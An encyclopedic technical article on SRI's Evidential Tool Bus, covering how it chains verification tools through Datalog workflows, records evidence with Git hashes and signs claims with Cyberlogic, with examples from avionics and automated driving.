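# The Evidential Tool Bus, a framework for combining verification tools and their evidence

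## The problem the Evidential Tool Bus was built to solve

The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) is a software framework that connects separate tools for checking software and system designs, runs them on a common problem and records what each has established. It comes from the Computer Science Laboratory of SRI International, a research institute in California. John Rushby proposed it in 2005, and Simon Cruanes, Grégoire Hamon, Sam Owre and Natarajan Shankar described a working design in 2013. SRI and the German institute fortiss later built a successor, ETB2. A user asks the bus a question, such as whether a design has a certain property, and gets back claims, with the evidence for each and a record of how they combine. In *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Shankar lists static and dynamic analysers, satisfiability solvers, model checkers and theorem provers as sources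 of this evidence. Engineers can use the result in an assurance case, the argument by which a developer tries to convince a certifier that a system is fit for use. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) applies the bus to an automated driving system.

### What the tools deliver

Verification tools take a precise description of a program or design and try to answer a question about it. They differ in how much human help they need and in what they return, and the second difference is the greater problem for anyone who wants to combine them.

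An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of the variables make a formula true, and returns such values if they exist. The formula may involve numbers, arrays and similar data. Rushby (2006), in *Harnessing Disruptive Innovation in Formal Verification*, explains the usual method with a small example. Suppose a formula contains the conditions x ≤ y and x < y + 1, where x and y are integers. The solver replaces the conditions with true-or-false symbols, P and Q, and a component that handles only such symbols looks for a combination that fits the rest of the formula. Say it picks P true and Q false. A second component, which handles arithmetic, finds that no integers fit, because P and Q must be true or false together. The solver adds that fact as a constraint and searches again, until it finds a solution or runs out of combinations. By 2006, SMT solvers such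 as SRI's Yices routinely handled tens of thousands of constraints and variables.

A model checker searches the possible behaviours of a system model for one that violates a property. What it returns on finding one is a counterexample, the sequence of states that leads to the violation. Some model checkers do this by handing the search to an SMT solver. To look for a violation after k steps, they ask the solver for states $s_0, \dots, s_k$ that satisfy

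$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k) \wedge \neg P(s_k)$$

where I holds of the permitted starting states, T holds when one state can follow another, and P is the property. Any solution is a counterexample. The lack of one proves only that no violation occurs at that length. To cover every length the checker can use k-induction: it shows that no violation occurs within the first k steps, and that k good states in a row always lead to another good one.

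An interactive theorem prover, such as SRI's PVS, checks a proof that a person guides. It can handle far more general statements than a model checker, but guiding it can take a lot of work. Rushby's example is the Biphase Mark protocol, a way of sending data between devices whose clocks disagree. One verification with PVS and a model checker needed 37 invariants (statements that hold in every state the system can reach), 4,000 proof steps and hours of computer time. Brown and Pike later verified the protocol with SRI's SAL model checkers in under ten seconds, though they still had to invent the main invariant themselves.

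Static analysers examine a program's text without running it. They work automatically and can rule out whole classes of error, such as division by zero or an access beyond the end of an array. Any program should be free of these errors, whatever its purpose, so a clean report doesn't show whether the program does what it is meant to do.

Large projects tend to need more than one of these tools. *Integrating Verification Components* (de Moura, Owre and colleagues, 2005) describes a system with too many states for a model checker to explore. A theorem prover helps build a smaller, finite approximation, which the model checker then explores. If the checker finds a counterexample, a satisfiability solver tests whether the original system could behave that way. If it could not, the solver's proof shows how to refine the approximation, and the process repeats.

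Building such a loop was hard because each technique was usually available only inside its own tool. BLAST, a verifier for C programs, discovers invariants that a theorem prover could use, but it did not normally output them. PVS had a built-in model checker that gave no counterexamples, because the prover accepted only a truth value or a list of further things to prove from its components and could not interpret a sequence of states. Rushby called this a "market failure" in which nobody released components separately because there were no users for them, and established tools could not adopt new techniques because each was built too tightly around its own.

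### Assurance cases and efficient arguments

Even perfect tool results don't justify letting an aircraft fly without an assurance case. An assurance case consists of claims about the system, an argument that connects them, and evidence for the lowest-level claims. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, reproduced in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for a given application in a given environment.

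Shankar sketches a very small one for a heating controller. The top claim is that the room stays between a minimum and a maximum temperature. The argument is that it will if heat leaks out no faster than assumed, the heater and sensor perform as assumed, and the software components do their jobs and exchange messages on time. Tools can supply evidence about the code and the timing, but the leakage rate has to be measured. Rushby (2012), in *HACMS Ground Team Integration*, makes the same distinction. Verification can remove "logic doubts" about whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not "epistemic doubts" about whether the assumptions are true of the world.

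Since somebody has to judge the whole argument, Shankar is concerned with how easily that person could find a mistake. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a report on designing software for certification, calls an argument efficient to the degree that a sceptical reviewer can spot its flaws by examining the individual steps, without testing or analysing the complete system. An efficient argument may still be wrong, but its errors should be obvious.

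Their example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, that caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people aboard died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed part of a duct that carried air at 400 °C or more. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that it "missed the key dangers". In Shankar and colleagues' view, the safety case drew attention away from the simple rule that fuel and sources of ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber. An argument from that rule would have required designers and maintainers to keep every hot part physically and thermally apart from fuel, and a reviewer could easily have detected a breach. They also advise designers to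 avoid any feature for which no such argument exists.

The inquiry's findings only partly support this reading. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) warns of "a false comfort in complexity" and recalls argument diagrams that were yards long, but he also makes many other complaints. The ministry had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer. The crews and engineers who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in it, and very few knew that it existed. Safety cases of the time tended to assume that the aircraft was safe and argue towards that answer, and this one was signed off with 40% of its risks not properly dealt with, including the fatal one. People who assume that an aircraft is safe can overlook a one-sentence rule as easily as a long document. The accident illustrates well what an efficient argument would look like, but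 it is weaker evidence that such an argument would have saved the aircraft. Verification tools would have had no bearing on most of these failings.

Tools also matter to efficiency because claims about them can be reused. If an argument relies on the claim that a type checker (a program that catches misuse of data) is sound, every project that uses the checker tests that claim, and a failure in any of them counts against it. Shankar and colleagues add that establishing such a claim is expensive, but many projects can share the cost. Reuse works only if reviewers know which tool established each claim, and on which input.

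### One-off chains and glue code

Engineers who needed several tools wrote glue code, short programs that translate one tool's output into another's input, and the combination lasted only as long as the project. Rushby (2005), in *An Evidential Tool Bus*, describes a successful example called LAST, a test generator for avionics code by Xia, Di Vito and Muñoz. LAST extends BLAST to handle non-linear arithmetic, using a numerical solver called RealPaver. On a Boeing autopilot simulator, it generated tests within minutes that almost fully met MC/DC, a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. To build it, its developers added 1,000 lines to the part that reads C code and 2,000 to RealPaver, and changed another 2,000 in BLAST. A new release of any of these components could require them to redo some of that work.

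Rushby worried more about what happens after glue code is written than about the effort of writing it. In 2012 Rushby told a panel that typical verifications still combined several tools and "lots of glue code into a one-off workflow", and that other people's results were almost impossible to replicate. A manufacturer such as Airbus needs to trust the claims these workflows produce, and may need to revisit a modified design in fifty years' time. Rushby gave no count of failed replications, so the claim about replication is an experienced practitioner's judgement. The time scale is hard to dispute, though, because aircraft such as the Nimrod, which had been flying since 1969, stay in service for decades.

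### From a shared logic to no logic at all

In 2005, Rushby judged a common scripting language with translators between file formats inadequate, because a script has to name the tools it calls and so breaks when the tools change. Rushby wanted an architecture that would last fifteen years or more. In the proposal, tools publish what they can do, users post queries, and the bus finds a tool that can answer. For example, the query "is A well typed?" returns yes, along with the exact call to the PVS type checker that established it. A query may also leave a value unspecified. If a user asks for some abstraction of system B (a simplified model of it), a suitable tool constructs one and returns a reference to it.

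Every answer has the form $T \vdash E : A$, which means that tool T provides evidence E for assertion A. Users can require a proof that an independent program can check, or accept something weaker, such as a tool's reputation, agreement between two different solvers, or a person's unsupported word. The bus records which kind of evidence was provided, and readers of the assurance case decide how much weight to give it.

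Answers can be used in further queries. In Rushby's example, the system to be verified has infinitely many states. Under one rule, a model checker can verify a safety property of a finite system. Under another, a property proved of a conservative abstraction, a simplified model that omits none of the original's behaviour, also holds of the original. With these rules the bus can call an abstraction tool and then a model checker, and the chain of answers is part of the evidence. Rushby likened this to Datalog, a logic language of facts and if-then rules, and the 2013 design adopted a modified form of it. The bus suits tools that exchange up to a few thousand messages in an analysis. The parts of an SMT solver may exchange billions, and Rushby left such tight combinations to the people who build solvers.

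In the 2005 design, the bus would interpret nearly all the data that tools exchanged. Rushby wanted this data to be formulas of a single logic, at least as expressive as that of PVS, with each tool working in some fragment of it. A first prototype followed, and in a 2008 talk, *PVS, SAL, and the ToolBus*, Rushby judged it "too heavyweight", partly because of this common logic. The new plan was to leave the meaning of the data opaque to the bus and to attach a label that gives its logic and its kind, such as "counterexample" or "state machine". Kirchner's undated SRI slides, *Distributing Formal Verification*, sketch a related design with a database in which tools register their languages.

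By 2012 the bus no longer had even the registered formats. Rushby described a bus with "no mandated logic, format, methodology", to which a developer could attach a tool by writing a wrapper, typically a dozen lines of Python. Rushby called this version "our third attempt, also the simplest" in *Technical Area 4*, at the opening meeting of HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

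The simplification made tools easy to attach, but it meant the bus did not check whether a formula had the same meaning in two tools. The people who write wrappers and rules had to ensure this instead. That is a substantial responsibility because, according to Rushby, most failures in verification come from incorrect formalisation, translation errors and bugs in language processing, and very few come from faulty deduction. A common logic would not have removed these errors, because every tool's language would still have needed a translation into it, but it would have given reviewers one fixed meaning against which to check each translation.

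### Who did what, and who paid

Rushby gave the talks that made the case for the bus, but he developed the idea with others. In the workshop paper *Integrating Verification Components* (2004), Leonardo de Moura, Owre, Harald Rueß, Rushby and Shankar proposed a "tool bus" for SAL on which each tool backs its judgments with evidence. They also let tools exchange labels for data whose content stayed private to one tool, so the opaque data of 2008 was in part a return to this earlier plan. The same five used the name "evidential tool bus" in their position paper of October 2005, which has the same main title as the 2004 paper. In 2006 Rushby acknowledged that the proposal "was developed with N. Shankar".

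Shankar was therefore a co-originator of the bus, and he co-wrote the 2013 paper with three others, not including Rushby. In the plan for HACMS, however, Rushby assigned further development of the bus to Hamon, and assigned Shankar separate work on trusted tools and on verifying systems part by part. The idea of an efficient argument comes from Shankar's side of the work and is absent from Rushby's early proposals.

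Public money paid for most of this work. The US National Science Foundation, DARPA and SRI supported the early papers. The foundation then funded a prototype, which Rushby had hoped to release in 2007. According to the grant abstract on the website Grantome, the goal was a "coherent chain of evidence from multiple sources" with the provenance of every link. The foundation, DARPA and NASA supported the 2013 design. By the start of HACMS, SRI was already using the bus in another DARPA project and, with Honeywell, in a NASA project.

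## Claims, rules and proofs in Datalog

By 2012 the bus no longer prescribed a logic for the data that tools exchange, but SRI still needed a language for claims and for the rules that combine them. It chose a variant of Datalog, which began as a database query language. Shankar calls it a "metalanguage", meaning that it describes what tools have established about formulas and programs written in other languages.

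### Facts, rules and proof trees

A Datalog fact consists of a predicate, which names a relation, and the constants it relates. For example, parent(alice, cho) might mean that Alice has Cho as a parent. A rule derives new facts from existing ones with the help of variables, which stand for any constant and which begin here with a capital letter. Two rules are enough to define ancestors:

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
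ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and". The second rule therefore makes Z an ancestor of X if Y is a parent of X and Z is an ancestor of Y.

Krötzsch (2025), in *Modern Datalog*, works through an example of a family with six people and five parent facts. The first rule yields five ancestor facts, one for each parent fact. The second rule then adds Alice's two known grandparents, Daniel and Eiko, as her ancestors. Another round adds nothing, so the evaluation stops. The order in which a system applies the rules does not affect the final set of facts.

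The evaluation must stop because these rules introduce no new constants. With six people, there are at most 6 × 6 = 36 ancestor facts. In general, a predicate with k arguments has at most $d^k$ facts over d constants.

Each derived fact has a proof tree. The fact is at the root, the conditions of the rule that produced it are beneath it, and the leaves are facts that the user supplied. In the tree for ancestor(alice, eiko), parent(alice, cho) and ancestor(cho, eiko) are beneath the root, and parent(cho, eiko) is beneath ancestor(cho, eiko). The ETB's proofs are trees of this kind, but most of their leaves come from tools.

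### From a query to a claim

On the bus, the same predicate expresses both a query and the claim that answers it. Rushby's example from 2012 is YicesCheck(Fmla, SAT?), where Fmla is a formula, or a file that contains one, and SAT? is a variable. A client (the program through which a person uses the bus) issues this predicate as a query. A server that has the Yices solver runs the check, fills in the variable and returns a claim, such as YicesCheck(Fmla, "satisfiable"), which the bus records in a table. The client can then issue YicesShowModel(Fmla, MODEL?) to get values that make the formula true.

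A client may also fill in both arguments and issue YicesCheck(Fmla, "satisfiable") as a query. The query looks the same as the claim, but a claim enters the table only when a tool or a rule has established it.

The bus evaluates an interpreted predicate, such as YicesCheck, by running a tool, and an uninterpreted predicate by applying Datalog rules. A set of these rules is called a workflow. ETB2 keeps separate databases of tools and workflows. According to fortiss' *Evidential Toolbus 2*, the workflows are for complex queries that no single tool can answer.

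Rushby gives a workflow with a single rule, shown here with longer variable names:

```
prove(File, Module, Property) :-
    sal_file(File),
    sal_smc(File, Property),
    sal_deadlock_check(File, Module).
```

The file is written in the language of SRI's SAL model checkers, and the module is part of the system that the file describes. Under the rule, the property counts as proved if the file is a proper SAL file, SAL's symbolic model checker verifies the property, and another tool finds no state in which the module gets stuck. The last condition is probably there because model checkers evaluate some properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", on endless runs of the system. A system that always gets stuck has no endless runs, so it satisfies every such property because there is no counterexample.

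Suppose a client issues the query prove(short.sal, main, th1). No tool is attached to "prove", so the bus looks for a rule whose left-hand side matches. It fills in short.sal as the file, main as the module and th1 as the property, which leaves three queries:

- sal_file(short.sal) asks whether the file is a proper SAL file.
- sal_smc(short.sal, th1) asks whether the model checker can verify th1.
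- sal_deadlock_check(short.sal, main) asks whether main is free of deadlock.

All three predicates are interpreted, so each query goes to a tool. If each tool returns a claim, the bus can add prove(short.sal, main, th1) as a fourth. This fourth claim is the root of the proof tree, and the three tool claims are the leaves. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, ETB2 evaluates the conditions from left to right and, if one fails, reports the failed step. A malformed file would therefore end this query in ETB2 before the model checker started.

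Rushby says of the leaves that "trust bottoms out here". The model checker may have searched millions of states to verify th1, but the tree records that work as a single leaf. A leaf carries an attestation, such as "proved by PVS" or "John says it's so", and no proof that the bus could examine. Some leaves come from people, because a wrapper can also pass a request to a colleague, as in Rushby's example "ask Sam to prove this".

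The leaves are this large by design. Shankar (2012), in *The Architecture of Inference from SMT to ETB*, contrasts earlier work on combining small reasoning steps with the "coarse-grained" integration of whole tools on the bus. Developers can still choose where the leaves begin. According to PyPI's *The Evidential Tool Bus*, the original ETB's software package includes a demonstration of k-induction built on the bus, with one group of rules to establish a fact and another to extract its proof. With rules, the tree can show the two parts of the k-induction argument separately, with a solver's answer under each, whereas a reader would see only the verdict if k-induction ran inside a single tool.

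### Listing every solution

An SMT solver normally returns one solution of a formula, but some analyses need all of them. Shankar gets them with four rules that call Yices repeatedly. Here are the first two, with a variable renamed:

```
sat(F, M)  :- yices(F, R, M), equal(R, 'sat').
unsat(F)   :- yices(F, R, M), equal(R, 'unsat').
```

Yices takes a formula F and returns a result R. If F is satisfiable, it also returns a model M, a set of values that makes F true. The other two rules build the list:

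```
allsat(F, All) :- sat(F, M), negateModel(F, M, G),
                  allsat(G, Rest), cons(M, Rest, All).
allsat(F, All) :- unsat(F), nil(All).
```

The first rule applies when F has a solution M. negateModel constructs a formula G that has every solution of F except M, the bus lists the solutions of G, and cons puts M at the front of that list. The second rule applies when F has no solutions, and uses nil to produce an empty list.

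For the formula "a or b", where a and b are each true or false, Yices might produce the following output, though it could find the solutions in another order.

| Formula | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | sat | a true, b true |
| a or b, without the first solution | sat | a true, b false |
| a or b, without the first two | sat | a false, b true |
| a or b, without all three | unsat | none |

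The last result triggers the final rule, and the bus starts from an empty list. It then goes back through the earlier calls and adds one solution for each, producing a list of three.

The tree for this list contains three "sat" results and one "unsat". Anyone can check a solution by putting its values into the formula. The "unsat" is the main concern, because the claim that there are no other solutions depends on that last call. If Yices wrongly returned "unsat" on the third call, the bus would produce a list of two solutions and a tree with no visible error. An error in negateModel could have the same effect, for example if it excluded every solution in which a is true instead of just one.

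"Unsat" is a positive answer that Yices must return before the rule that tests for it can apply. In ordinary Datalog, users usually treat any fact that the rules do not derive as false. If Shankar had defined unsat(F) as the absence of a solution from Yices, a timeout on the third call would have looked like proof that only two solutions exist. With the actual rules, a timeout gives neither "sat" nor "unsat", so neither allsat rule applies and the bus derives no claim about the complete list, though the two solutions already found remain valid.

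### How tool calls change the language

In *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus*, Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues (2014) explain how the language differs from a database query language. Their main example is that a predicate can invoke an external tool. They describe an abstract machine, an idealised computer defined step by step, that evaluates queries in this variant. They regard its treatment of tool calls as more expressive than Datalog's usual built-in predicates.

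Built-in predicates perform operations such as comparing two numbers. As Krötzsch explains, Datalog systems typically require every variable in a rule to appear in some ordinary condition, so the system finds values for the variables from its stored facts and uses the built-in predicate only to test them. YicesCheck, by contrast, takes one argument as input and produces a value for the other, which may not have appeared anywhere before.

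A tool can therefore run only when its inputs are known. ETB2 records this with a mode, which marks each input with a plus sign and each output with a minus sign. In this notation, the yices predicate in Shankar's rules would have the mode (+,−,−), and negateModel would have (+,+,−). Because inputs must be known first, the order of conditions matters, unlike in pure Datalog. In an engine that works from left to right, negateModel has to come after sat, because there is no model to exclude until Yices has found one.

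Pure Datalog also gives the same set of facts on every run, but tool calls can break this too. Yices can return any solution first, so two runs of allsat on "a or b" may list the solutions in different orders. Both lists are correct, so an engineer comparing the runs can't treat every difference as a sign of a fault. The rules may also change during a run. In one demonstration listed on PyPI, a wrapper creates new lemmas as Datalog clauses while it works, so a reviewer who reads only the original workflow won't see every rule behind the result.

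The most serious loss is the guarantee that evaluation ends, which depended on a fixed set of constants. Krötzsch notes that the guarantee fails once a function can introduce new values, such as the successor of a number, and negateModel introduces a new formula each time it runs. Evaluation still ends for "a or b", because n true-or-false variables have at most $2^n$ solutions, which eventually run out. But it can take a long time. If a formula leaves 20 such variables unconstrained, it has 1,048,576 solutions, and allsat needs a solver call for each. Rushby had intended the bus for analyses with a few thousand messages.

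For the formula "x is an integer above 0", Yices might return x = 1, then x = 2 once negateModel has excluded 1, and so on. Every call succeeds, but none returns "unsat", so the last rule never applies and the bus never derives an allsat claim. A better engine wouldn't help, because no finite list contains all the solutions. The user could add a limit of 100, but the claim would then have to be that these are 100 solutions, which is much weaker than an allsat claim.

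The bus also cannot reliably detect such workflows in advance. Krötzsch points out that no general method can decide whether a Datalog program with functions of this kind will stop, and that most current systems leave the matter to their users. For an assurance case, an endless query is at least a safe failure, because it wastes computer time without adding a false claim.

### What a finished proof shows

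A finished tree proves its top claim if each rule's conclusion is true whenever its conditions are, and each tool's answer is correct. The leaves are then true by assumption, and the claims above them follow one rule at a time, up to the top. A simple program could check that every step matches a rule without rerunning the tools, but it could not check that the rules are sound or that the tools' answers are correct.

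The first assumption can easily fail, as it does in Rushby's own rule. In SAL, a theorem names the module that it is about, but nothing in the rule requires this to be the module in the query. Suppose short.sal contained a second module, spare, which never deadlocks. A client could ask for prove(short.sal, spare, th1), where th1 is a theorem about main. The model checker would verify th1, the deadlock checker would find no deadlock in spare, and the bus would return the claim even though no tool had checked main for deadlock. The wrappers could not catch the mistake, since neither tool receives both the property and the module. A fourth condition that ties the theorem to the module would repair the rule. The slip matters little in itself, because the rule was on a slide meant to show the notation, but a similar one could be easier to miss in a real workflow, which may have dozens of lines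 instead of one.

A claim's name also doesn't show how strong the claim is, because Datalog accepts a fact if any rule yields it. If somebody added a rule that counted any property as proved as long as the file was a proper SAL file, the bus would apply it just as it applies the original rule. A reviewer therefore has to read both the claim at the top and the tree below it, which shows which rule the bus used.

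This affects a distinction that Rushby draws between workflows for discovery and workflows for certification. Engineers who are still exploring a design want a quick answer, so a discovery workflow might call many SMT solvers and take the first result. For certification, the workflow might require all the solvers to agree or call only one that the certifier trusts. With two solvers, here called a and b, the difference might look like this:

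```
quick_unsat(F)  :- a(F, 'unsat').
quick_unsat(F)  :- b(F, 'unsat').
agreed_unsat(F) :- a(F, 'unsat'), b(F, 'unsat').
```

Separate rules give alternatives, and conditions within one rule must all hold. The three rules need different names because, if they shared one, either solver alone could satisfy a query meant to require both. To take whichever result came first, the workflow would also have to query the bus to find out which tool had finished, and Rushby mentions a query for that.

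Agreement between solvers makes the second assumption safer, because two independent programs are unlikely to have the same bug. It does not protect against a faulty translation that gives both the same wrong formula. According to Rushby, faulty translations cause far more trouble than faulty deduction, so the extra solver guards against the less common problem.

### Resolute, a language tied to the design

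Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) describe Resolute, a language they call very similar to the ETB's in syntax and semantics. They developed it at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota for HACMS, the same DARPA programme for which SRI was developing the bus. Resolute, like the ETB, builds an assurance case as a proof from a user's claims and rules, but its rules refer directly to a model of the system in AADL, a standard language for describing a system's hardware and software and the connections between them.

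One of their claims is that other processes cannot alter the memory of a process p. Under one rule, the claim holds if the model shows that p runs on seL4, an operating-system kernel that enforces such protection. Under another, it holds if every process that shares p's memory is safe. Resolute looks up those processes in the model and generates a subclaim for each. The published ETB examples have no such "for all". An ETB rule could name the processes, or call a tool that lists them and then work through the list one at a time, much as allsat does with solutions.

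Gacek and colleagues tried this on a small drone whose motor controller was supposed to accept only messages that had passed through a decryption component. Resolute proved the claim on a simplified model. When they used a model with a safety controller that could bypass decryption, the proof failed under the same rules, and Resolute traced the problem to that controller. The full model of the drone had seven times as many software components, but very few rules had to change. The main exception was a recursive rule that followed messages back from component to component. Data flowed in loops in the full model, so a claim about a component could depend on itself, and they had to write a more elaborate rule.

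Like ETB, Resolute never treats a missing proof as proof of the opposite, so a user who wants to show that memory has been violated needs a separate claim with its own rules. In both systems, a computation that never ends will hold up the search for a proof. Resolute requires computations to be deterministic, whereas an ETB discovery workflow may depend on which solver finishes first.

According to Gacek and colleagues, the ETB concentrates on running tools in many places and recording which ones ran. Because it has no model of the system's architecture, it can work with designs in any notation, but an engineer who adds a component must make sure that the rules, or the tools they call, take account of it. Resolute does this automatically for anything in the AADL model. It cannot check whether the user's rules are sensible, which Gacek and colleagues leave to expert review.

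## Running tools, storing evidence and recording who vouches for it

Each tool claim in an ETB proof tree comes from running a tool on a particular machine, with a particular version of a file. A reviewer therefore needs to know what ran, on which input, and who vouches for the result.

### One request through the original bus

To find out whether the formula in a file called brakes.ys has a solution, an engineer might type YicesCheck(brakes.ys, SAT?) into a client, which in 2012 was usually a simple command shell. According to Rushby, the client connects to one server through an interface of about 20 methods and holds no ETB state. If the engineer's laptop breaks, the record of the work is still on the servers. SRI also had a graphical client for one DARPA project, and Rushby hoped that existing safety case editors, such as Adelard's ASCE, would become clients too.

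Some servers run many tools and others run none, so the server that receives the query may not have Yices. Every server is connected to every other, either on a local network or through SSH tunnels (encrypted links between distant machines), so the query can go to one that has it. The engineer doesn't need to know which. A small Python program on each server sends messages to the others at regular intervals and when something happens, which lets servers join and leave.

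On the server with Yices, a short Python wrapper runs the solver on the file and returns a claim, such as YicesCheck(brakes.ys, "satisfiable"), or an "error claim" if something goes wrong. The bus enters the claim in the claims table, a detailed log from which engineers later produce the assurance case. The wrapper's author decides how much each predicate covers. For example, a wrapper for PVS might offer one predicate for a single proof and another for all the proofs in a file.

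### What a hash fixes

The claim would be of little use if nobody could tell which version of brakes.ys Yices had read. Each server therefore keeps its files in a Git repository, which stores successive versions of each file. The bus refers to a file by its path and its SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, so a claim about the old version can't be mistaken for a claim about the new one. Each server updates its files only when it needs them, so copies on different servers can differ, but the hash shows whether a copy is the right one.

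Decades later, a reviewer with the repository could use the hash to retrieve the exact file that Yices examined. But the hash doesn't show that the examination was sound. If Yices had a bug or the wrapper misread its output, the claim could be wrong even though it pointed to the right file. The hash also covers only the file that the claim names. If brakes.ys loaded definitions from a second file, somebody could change that file without affecting the first hash. A workflow has to track such dependencies itself. One of the demonstrations listed on PyPI does this for a program's source and object files.

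SHA-1 protects better against accidents than against fraud. Attackers can now construct two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest supplier could in principle submit a harmless file for checking and deliver the other. Recent versions of Git detect the known forms of this attack. Shankar lists SHA-1 among cryptographic sources of software risk in the same slides that present Git as ETB2's way of identifying files.

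In 2012 Rushby described the bus's fault tolerance, load balancing, security and job management as limited. The first two limitations are mostly inconvenient, since a server failure might lose a long run, or one server might be overloaded while another is idle. Security matters more for certification. An SSH tunnel stops outsiders from altering messages, but it doesn't stop a connected server from returning a claim for a run that never happened. Research partners may accept that risk, but a manufacturer with dozens of suppliers has more reason to worry.

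### How ETB2 divides the work

ETB2 has a query processor at its centre, which takes a query and produces claims with their evidence. fortiss lists four databases around it:

- The tools database holds a specification of each tool on the node, which is ETB2's name for a server.
- The workflows database holds the Datalog rules.
- The servers database lists the remote nodes to which this node subscribes.
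- The claims database holds the claims that the node has established.

The files that support the claims go into a separate evidence repository, which fortiss calls "tamper-resistant". In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, ETB2 manages these files under hash identifiers. These identifiers make tampering easy to detect, as long as nobody can also alter the claim that contains the identifier, but they can't stop somebody from deleting a file.

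Subscriptions replace the original arrangement, in which every server connected to every other. Each organisation that contributes a tool now runs its own node, and a node that receives a workflow finds the tools it needs on other nodes. In the paper on automated driving, for example, OpenSBT tests driving systems in simulation and needs a powerful machine, while HyTeM derives operating limits from records of past runs and needs much less computing power. The two tools can run on separate nodes, with HyTeM's output as OpenSBT's input.

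Developers write ETB2 wrappers in Java by completing a template that the framework generates. The published wrapper for OpenSBT is about 20 lines long. It builds a command from the query's inputs, runs it, reads the output as a list of file names, copies those files into the node's storage and adds a claim to the database.

According to fortiss' *Evidential Tool Bus*, the services run in containers, which package a program with the libraries and settings it needs. fortiss gives scalability as the reason, but containers could also help with the fifty-year problem that worried Rushby. A file's hash identifies what the tool examined, and an archived container would preserve the version of the tool used.

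### Claims from other organisations

For claims that cross company boundaries, SRI and fortiss turned to Cyberlogic, a logic of signed statements that dates from a 2003 conference talk. Ruess and Shankar (2023), in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic*, write its basic formula as

$$K \rhd \varphi$$

which means "K attests φ". K is a principal, such as a company or a server, and φ is a statement. Each principal has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. K signs φ with the private key, which produces a certificate c. Anyone can decrypt c with the public key, and if the result is φ, then c is evidence that K attests φ.

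The statement itself may be false. In Cyberlogic, φ implies that K attests φ, because any principal may attest to something true, but the reverse does not hold. To get from the attestation to φ, a user must add an assumption that K has authority over statements of that kind:

$$(K \rhd \varphi) \Rightarrow \varphi$$

In Ruess and Shankar's example, a user accepts a principal's attestations about any formula of linear arithmetic, but about nothing else. On the bus, a certifier might accept SRI's word that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula correctly describes an aircraft. A principal can also delegate authority to another principal, and a chain of delegations ends at a certification authority that everyone has agreed to trust.

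Sometimes the signer's identity is not enough, because a trusted party may have relied on somebody else's work. Cyberlogic has a second operator for this. $KB_Q(\varphi)$ means that φ follows from what the principals in the set Q have in their own databases. Ruess and Shankar use it in a rule with three principals. K trusts T's evidence but not all of U's:

$$KB_{\{K,T\}}(K \rhd critical(ok)) \wedge KB_{\{K,T,U\}}(K \rhd nonCritical(ok)) \Rightarrow K \rhd KB_{\emptyset}(all(ok))$$

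This rule lets K attest as common knowledge that everything is in order if both kinds of check succeed. The proof for the critical parts may rely only on K and T, while the proof for the rest may also rely on U.

Suppose K is a car maker, T a test laboratory and U the supplier of a camera. The critical check is that the car brakes in time, and the non-critical one is that the dashboard shows the right icons. If T establishes the braking claim from its own measurements and U reports on the icons, both conditions hold. But if the braking argument needs the camera's range and only U has measured it, the first condition fails because the proof uses U's database. This is so even if U's signature on the figure is valid. K then has to measure the range itself or pay T to do so.

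The rule can only exclude sources that the parties declare. If T copied U's figure into its own database as though T had made the measurement, the proof would still succeed.

A certification workflow might require solvers to agree, and the same operator strengthens that requirement. Another of Ruess and Shankar's rules lets K attest φ only if two other principals each attest it from their own knowledge alone. Without that restriction, one principal could repeat what the other had said, and K would count a single check twice.

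It is less clear how much of this ETB2 uses. In Shankar's account, Cyberlogic authenticates claims and authorises services, and fortiss describes ETB2's policies as Cyberlogic specifications. But the published workflow for automated driving is written in ordinary Datalog, without attestations.

### Valid signatures on wrong claims

Ruess and Shankar say that Cyberlogic's correct functioning depends mainly on correct policies, a working public-key system and secure ciphers. Their worked example shows how easily a policy can be weaker than it looks. Hospital A will accept B as a hospital if two hospitals other than A vouch for it. In the example, those two are C and B itself, so B is accepted with only one other hospital vouching for it, even though every attestation is valid.

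An honest party with a faulty tool is a harder case, because the policy may be fine too. The OpenSBT wrapper illustrates this. Its declared inputs are the system to be tested, a file of specifications and a file that describes the conditions in which the car will operate. The printed code reads the last two like this:

```
File specs = new File(arg2);
File oddFile = new File(arg2);
```

Both lines use the second argument, so the wrapper never reads the file of operating conditions. Later it overwrites the third argument, which should hold that file, with the location of a test result. This may just be a mistake made in preparing the example for print. But a company that ran the code as printed could sign the resulting claim in good faith, and every signature check would succeed even though OpenSBT had not received the right conditions.

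Cyberlogic lets a principal withdraw authority, and attestations can include a time. To show that it signed a statement after noon, a principal includes a certificate from a trusted clock that noon has passed. To show that the principal signed before noon, the clock's operator countersigns the statement. Under Ruess and Shankar's simple revocation rule, an attestation counts if it is dated before some time up to which the signer's authority had not been revoked.

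This works well for a stolen key, since anything signed before the theft remains good, but badly for a faulty tool. If engineers found a bug in 2030 that had been in a solver since 2026, revoking the solver's authority would leave four years of doubtful claims in force. Ruess and Shankar mention that more refined rules are possible. The claims database would help more here, because ETB2 tracks the tools and workflows behind each claim. Engineers could find the affected claims and rerun the checks with a repaired solver.

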